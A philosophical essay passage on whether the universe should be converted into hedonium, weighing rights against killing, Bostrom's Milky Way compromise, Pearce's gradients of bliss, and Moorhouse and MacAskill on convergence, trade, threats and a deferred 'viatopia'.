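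Preston-Roedder (2014), in *A Better World*, discusses Thomas Nagel's defence of such rights. If we have rights, for example against torture by the police, our moral status is more valuable than if we have none. So we would all be better off if we had rights, and Nagel thinks this gives us a reason to believe that we do. This looks like wishful thinking, since it would also be good for us if we survived death, but that isn't evidence that we do. The argument would have more force if morality were partly a matter of which ways of regarding one another we have most reason to adopt. A hedonist will deny that it is, and will also say that a status makes no one's life better unless it affects how they feel.

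Many people who believe in constraints think they can be broken when enough is at stake, so that it might be right to kill one innocent person to save a million. An advocate of hedonium can reply that far more than a million lives are at stake. But each of the million would be a victim if they died, whereas nobody is a victim if we don't create hedonium. Someone could therefore hold that a constraint can be broken to prevent enormous harms but not to create new beings, however happy. She could hold this even if she accepts the total view of which outcomes are better, because her claim is only about when killing is permissible.

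Consent would remove the objection from rights, since people can waive their rights. If everyone freely chose to become hedonium, the only remaining question would be whether they had chosen well. But if even one in a million of the Earth's eight billion people refused, that would be 8,000 people, and small children and animals couldn't consent. A constraint against killing would protect those who refused, but it wouldn't allow them to stop the others from converting themselves.

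### Sparing the Milky Way

Bostrom is reluctant to accept our deaths for the sake of a greater good. He suggests converting everything into hedonium except a small preserve, such as the Milky Way. That would still convert a hundred billion galaxies, and humans and other animals would have a whole galaxy in which to build civilisations that could last for billions of years.

Let G be the value of a galaxy of hedonium and h the value of whatever happens in the preserve. Converting everything produces (10¹¹ + 1) × G, and keeping the preserve produces 10¹¹ × G + h. The compromise therefore produces G − h less value, which is at most about 10⁻¹¹ of the total. The same fraction of a million dollars is a thousandth of a cent.

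But G − h does not depend on the number of other galaxies. Häggström (2014), in *Superintelligence odds and ends II*, imagines that 10²⁴ beings might thrive in the preserve, whereas the same galaxy could have held 10⁴⁵ even happier beings. On these figures, h is less than 10⁻²¹ of G, so the compromise gives up practically all of a galaxy's hedonium.

Bostrom says that someone who prefers the preserve can't hold that acting permissibly always comes first, but can still place great weight on morality. Häggström doubts this. The decision affects only the Milky Way, so he thinks that what happens elsewhere is irrelevant to how wrong it is. If hedonistic utilitarianism is true, keeping the preserve would be many orders of magnitude worse than every other immoral act in our planet's history. Appealing to the small fraction of the universe lost seems to him like excusing a murder because over seven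 billion other people are still alive. He shares Bostrom's preference for the preserve but denies that the size of the rest of the universe can justify it.

Häggström is right about a strict maximiser who thinks value is linear. She might still accept the compromise as a bargain. Demanding the Milky Way might put the other galaxies at risk, for example because its inhabitants would fight back. If the demand would add more than about one in a hundred billion to the risk of losing all the other galaxies, she should let the inhabitants keep the Milky Way. But she would no longer have this reason once the other galaxies were secure.

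A moral constraint against killing might provide a more lasting reason for the compromise, but it protects only inhabited places. If Earth is the only inhabited place, people could spare the solar system and convert the several hundred billion other star systems in the Milky Way without violating the constraint. To justify keeping the whole galaxy, they would also need a claim to room for their descendants, or the freedom to keep something for themselves even though it would do more good as hedonium.

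The table shows what several views of right action imply if total pleasure determines which outcome is best, value is linear, and only Earth is inhabited.

| View of right action | Convert everything | Convert all but the Milky Way | Convert nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximising | Required | Wrong | Wrong |
| Satisficing, where half the best possible value is enough | Permissible | Permissible | Wrong |
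| Maximising within a constraint against killing | Wrong | Wrong, because most of the Milky Way is empty | Wrong |
| A constraint against killing, with wide freedom to pursue one's own aims | Wrong | Permissible | Permissible |

A ceiling on value supports the compromise only if something besides pleasure counts in favour of the preserve. If w in the earlier formula w/(w + 1) is the number of galaxies of hedonium, adding the Milky Way to the other 10¹¹ raises the value by only about 10⁻²², but a maximiser will still choose the higher value. If the survival of human civilisation had a value of its own, equal to just a billionth of the ceiling, it would be worth about ten trillion times as much as the last galaxy of hedonium.

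Moral uncertainty can also support the compromise, depending on how we deal with it. If we weight each theory by the size of the stakes it implies, we may still end up using every galaxy as a linear theory recommends. If we divided the galaxies in proportion to our confidence in each theory, 10 per cent confidence in a theory that favours human civilisation would justify reserving ten billion galaxies for it. Shulman and Bostrom think that, on the most plausible approaches, we would set aside at least some resources for existing humans, even if we thought it would probably be better to use everything for minds that get more welfare from it.

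### Bliss that people can live with

Pearce argues that classical utilitarianism may be a greater threat to intelligent life than negative utilitarianism. Once intelligent beings had abolished suffering, a negative utilitarian would think they had no further duties, but a classical utilitarian would still have to launch a utilitronium shockwave, converting even a blissful civilisation into something with more pleasure. The inhabitants of that civilisation would be in the same position as the victims in Knutsson's Suboptimal Paradise.

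Pearce's gradients of bliss are supposed to improve people's lives without replacing anybody. He thinks utilitronium appeals to almost nobody partly because people expect to lose their identity. If someone turned the matter in your body into utilitronium, the bliss wouldn't seem to be yours. But you would seem to keep most of your memories, values and preferences if you raised your hedonic set-point, the level of happiness to which you tend to return.

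Pearce isn't sure that this continuity is real or that it matters. He notes that people who lose their sense of self during sexual ecstasy rarely complain, and often wish the experience lasted longer. But they expect to be themselves again, so we can infer little from their reactions about whether they would accept bliss if their sense of self never returned.

His other argument should appeal even to a classical utilitarian. Intelligence depends on responding differently to good and bad news, and a mind in uniform bliss feels the same about both. A mind whose bliss rises and falls could still think critically and take care of the universe. A maximiser therefore has a reason to keep some intelligent caretakers, but only as many as the hedonium needs.

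In *The Hedonistic Imperative* (Pearce and Joy, 2025), an interview with William Joy, Pearce says that raising your set-point doesn't oblige you to change your values or relationships. He suggests studying people such as Jo Cameron, whose unusual genes give her an extremely high set-point. But he then calls this "the homely story" he tells conservative audiences. When Joy asks whether human-like minds have a place in the future, Pearce says no, and adds that "archaic humans should be reprogrammed or retired", along with the rest of the animal kingdom.

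Whether Pearce's proposal is compatible with people's rights therefore depends on what reprogramming involves and whether people can refuse it. If an adult chooses a treatment that makes her much happier, she survives to enjoy it and can still care about the same people and projects. If the authorities forced her to become a mind with none of her memories or aims, they would come much closer to replacing her. Pearce expects that getting global consent, or even acquiescence, to redesigning nature will be slow and difficult.

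### Who could settle the matter

Even someone who was right about the best use of the universe might have no authority to impose it, just as a doctor with the right diagnosis can't operate on an adult who refuses. The question of authority would be less urgent if everyone would eventually agree on that use. Moorhouse and MacAskill consider this possibility in *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), published by the research organisation Forethought. A surprising number of people who read their drafts thought even a global dictator would have a good chance of producing a mostly great future, because under the right conditions he would work out what was valuable and want to promote it.

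Moorhouse and MacAskill doubt that most people would converge in this way. Today's agreement about health and wealth is little evidence that they would, since these serve almost any purpose and people have done very little moral reflection. With more reflection their views may diverge, just as two people who walk in different directions from the same spot are still close together after ten metres but may be far apart after a hundred miles. Even two people who became classical utilitarians would still have to agree about which experiences are best and which physical structures produce them most efficiently.

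The prospects for agreement also depend on whether there are objective moral truths. If there are none, Moorhouse and MacAskill see little reason to expect people to reach the same detailed views. If such truths exist, they may seem so alien that people who learned them wouldn't want to act on them. Greater wealth might make people more altruistic once they had everything they wanted for themselves, but the evidence so far isn't encouraging. The world's billionaires give away about $50 billion a year, about 6 per cent of what their $16 trillion would earn at a 5 per cent return.

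If people won't agree, they could vote. But a majority might ban something that a minority values highly, and someone has to decide who gets a vote. Shulman and Bostrom point out that rapidly multiplying digital minds could become an enormous supermajority, with a democratic claim to control the government and the system of property. Any group that could make such minds could create voters who shared its aims. Denying digital minds the vote would prevent this, but Shulman and Bostrom warn that privileging humans over minds like ours could resemble a doctrine of racial supremacy.

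### Trade and threats

Moorhouse and MacAskill are more hopeful about trade. If most people want a common-sense utopia and a smaller group are total utilitarians, the first group could have the Milky Way and the second all the other galaxies. Each would then get a future close to the best possible by its own standards. This resembles Bostrom's compromise, but each group only has to prefer the division to what it would get without a deal, not believe that it is morally best.

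The deal works because one group can be almost fully satisfied with a single galaxy and the other can't. Trades are also possible if some people care about nearby stars and others about distant ones, or if some want resources sooner than others. But if two groups both have linear values and want to fill every galaxy with different things, they may have little to trade, and if they have equal power, each might get half of what it wants.

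Two groups with different values could do better than an equal division of resources if the same resources served both sets of values. For example, a hedonist and someone who prizes wisdom might agree to create beings who are both blissful and wise. If, on each view, such beings achieve more than half of the most that the same resources could achieve, both sides should prefer this to an equal division. In *peterbarnett's shortform*, the forum user peterbarnett suspects that such a compromise would disappoint everyone. He thinks it would probably be better for people who want to optimise to do so fully with their share of the universe, and for others to do as they like with theirs, under rules against extreme suffering. If the best use of resources is pure hedonium, he is probably right, because memory and learning take up hardware that could be producing pleasure.

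Whether trade leads to a very good future also depends on how much power people with the right values start with. Moorhouse and MacAskill roughly guess that altruists are ten times as common among people with linear preferences as in the whole population. If one person in 1,000 were an altruist, altruists would then be about 1 per cent of the people competing for the distant galaxies. If the true view is linear and there is little to gain from trade, the future might achieve only about 1 per cent of its possible value, even if all the altruists accepted the true view. Overall, though, these arguments led MacAskill to raise his estimate of the future's expected value, if we survive, from under 1 per cent of what it could be to between 5 and 10 per cent.

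Threats could destroy the gains from trade. Moorhouse and MacAskill imagine that Bob cares a great deal about animals and Alice doesn't. Alice can threaten to mistreat many animals unless Bob gives her resources for purposes he considers worthless. Whether or not he gives in, he will probably think the world is worse than it would have been without her.

Suppose people carry out threats by filling 1 per cent of the galaxies with suffering, and fill the rest with happiness. As in the earlier example with 1 per cent dolorium, the future would be worse than an empty universe if suffering counted more than 99 times as much as happiness. On a view that puts separate ceilings of equal size on good and bad, civilisations might reach both, and the future would have zero value overall.

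People with good values may also be less willing to make threats, so they could lose most of their resources to extortion even if nobody ever carried out a threat. A legal system could forbid threats, but Moorhouse and MacAskill aren't sure that everyone would accept it or that it would last. They admit they haven't studied the problem much. Little public research exists, partly because spreading knowledge of threats may make them more likely.

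### Leaving the decision for later

Whatever procedure people use, a decision made too early could be irreversible. Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* warns that values, institutions and the distribution of power might become locked in during the coming century. If a few people held all the power when that happened, there might be no one to represent the right values in the bargaining.

Someone who expects this might conclude that she should try to gain as much power as she can. Moorhouse and MacAskill reject this conclusion using a rough calculation. If she has a billionth of all power and increases it a hundredfold, then on their figures the future would have about a millionth of the value it would have if she controlled everything. They compare this with a scenario in which people with different starting points would often converge on the same values, humanity has an 80 per cent chance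 of surviving, and a surviving civilisation would achieve 10 per cent of the possible value. In that scenario, raising the chance of survival by one in 100,000 would also add a millionth, and they think someone who devoted her life to it could do better than that. This shows at most that seizing power is an inefficient way to do good, and someone who believes in constraints would object even if it were efficient.

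In Forethought's *Viatopia* (2026), MacAskill proposes aiming for a "viatopia", a society that is in a good position to choose. It would be a stopping place on the way to a future close to the best possible, even if nobody yet knows what that future would look like. He compares aiming for viatopia to giving a good education to a teenager who doesn't yet know what she wants to do with her life. He prefers this approach to utopianism, which aims at a particular ideal society, because he thinks our descendants would probably find any utopia we designed today abhorrent. He also prefers it to "protopianism", which solves the most urgent problems one at a time, because he thinks protopianism gives too little guidance when many huge problems arrive together.

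His provisional list of what such a society needs includes a very low risk of catastrophe, the ability to avoid war and benefit from trade, and ways of making decisions in which better arguments tend to win. It should also keep a wide range of futures possible. He and Ord have promoted one version, the "long reflection", in which humanity makes itself safe and then debates what the best society would be.

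Anyone unsure about hedonium has a strong reason to wait. A civilisation of thinking people could still make hedonium later, but a universe of hedonium would contain nobody able to change course. Waiting would also lose very little value, on Bostrom's figures for delay. But someone who is certain that hedonium is best sees no value in keeping other futures possible, and she may fear that a long debate will end with the wrong answer.

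Waiting also favours some parties over others. People who would be satisfied with modest resources now may want far more once they are very rich, so a bargain made early could leave more for everyone else than one made late. The institutions of a viatopia must be stable enough that nobody can easily overturn them, so their designers would have a lasting influence. And if nobody may convert a galaxy until most people agree on how to use it, those who want to leave the cosmos alone get their way as long as the disagreement lasts.
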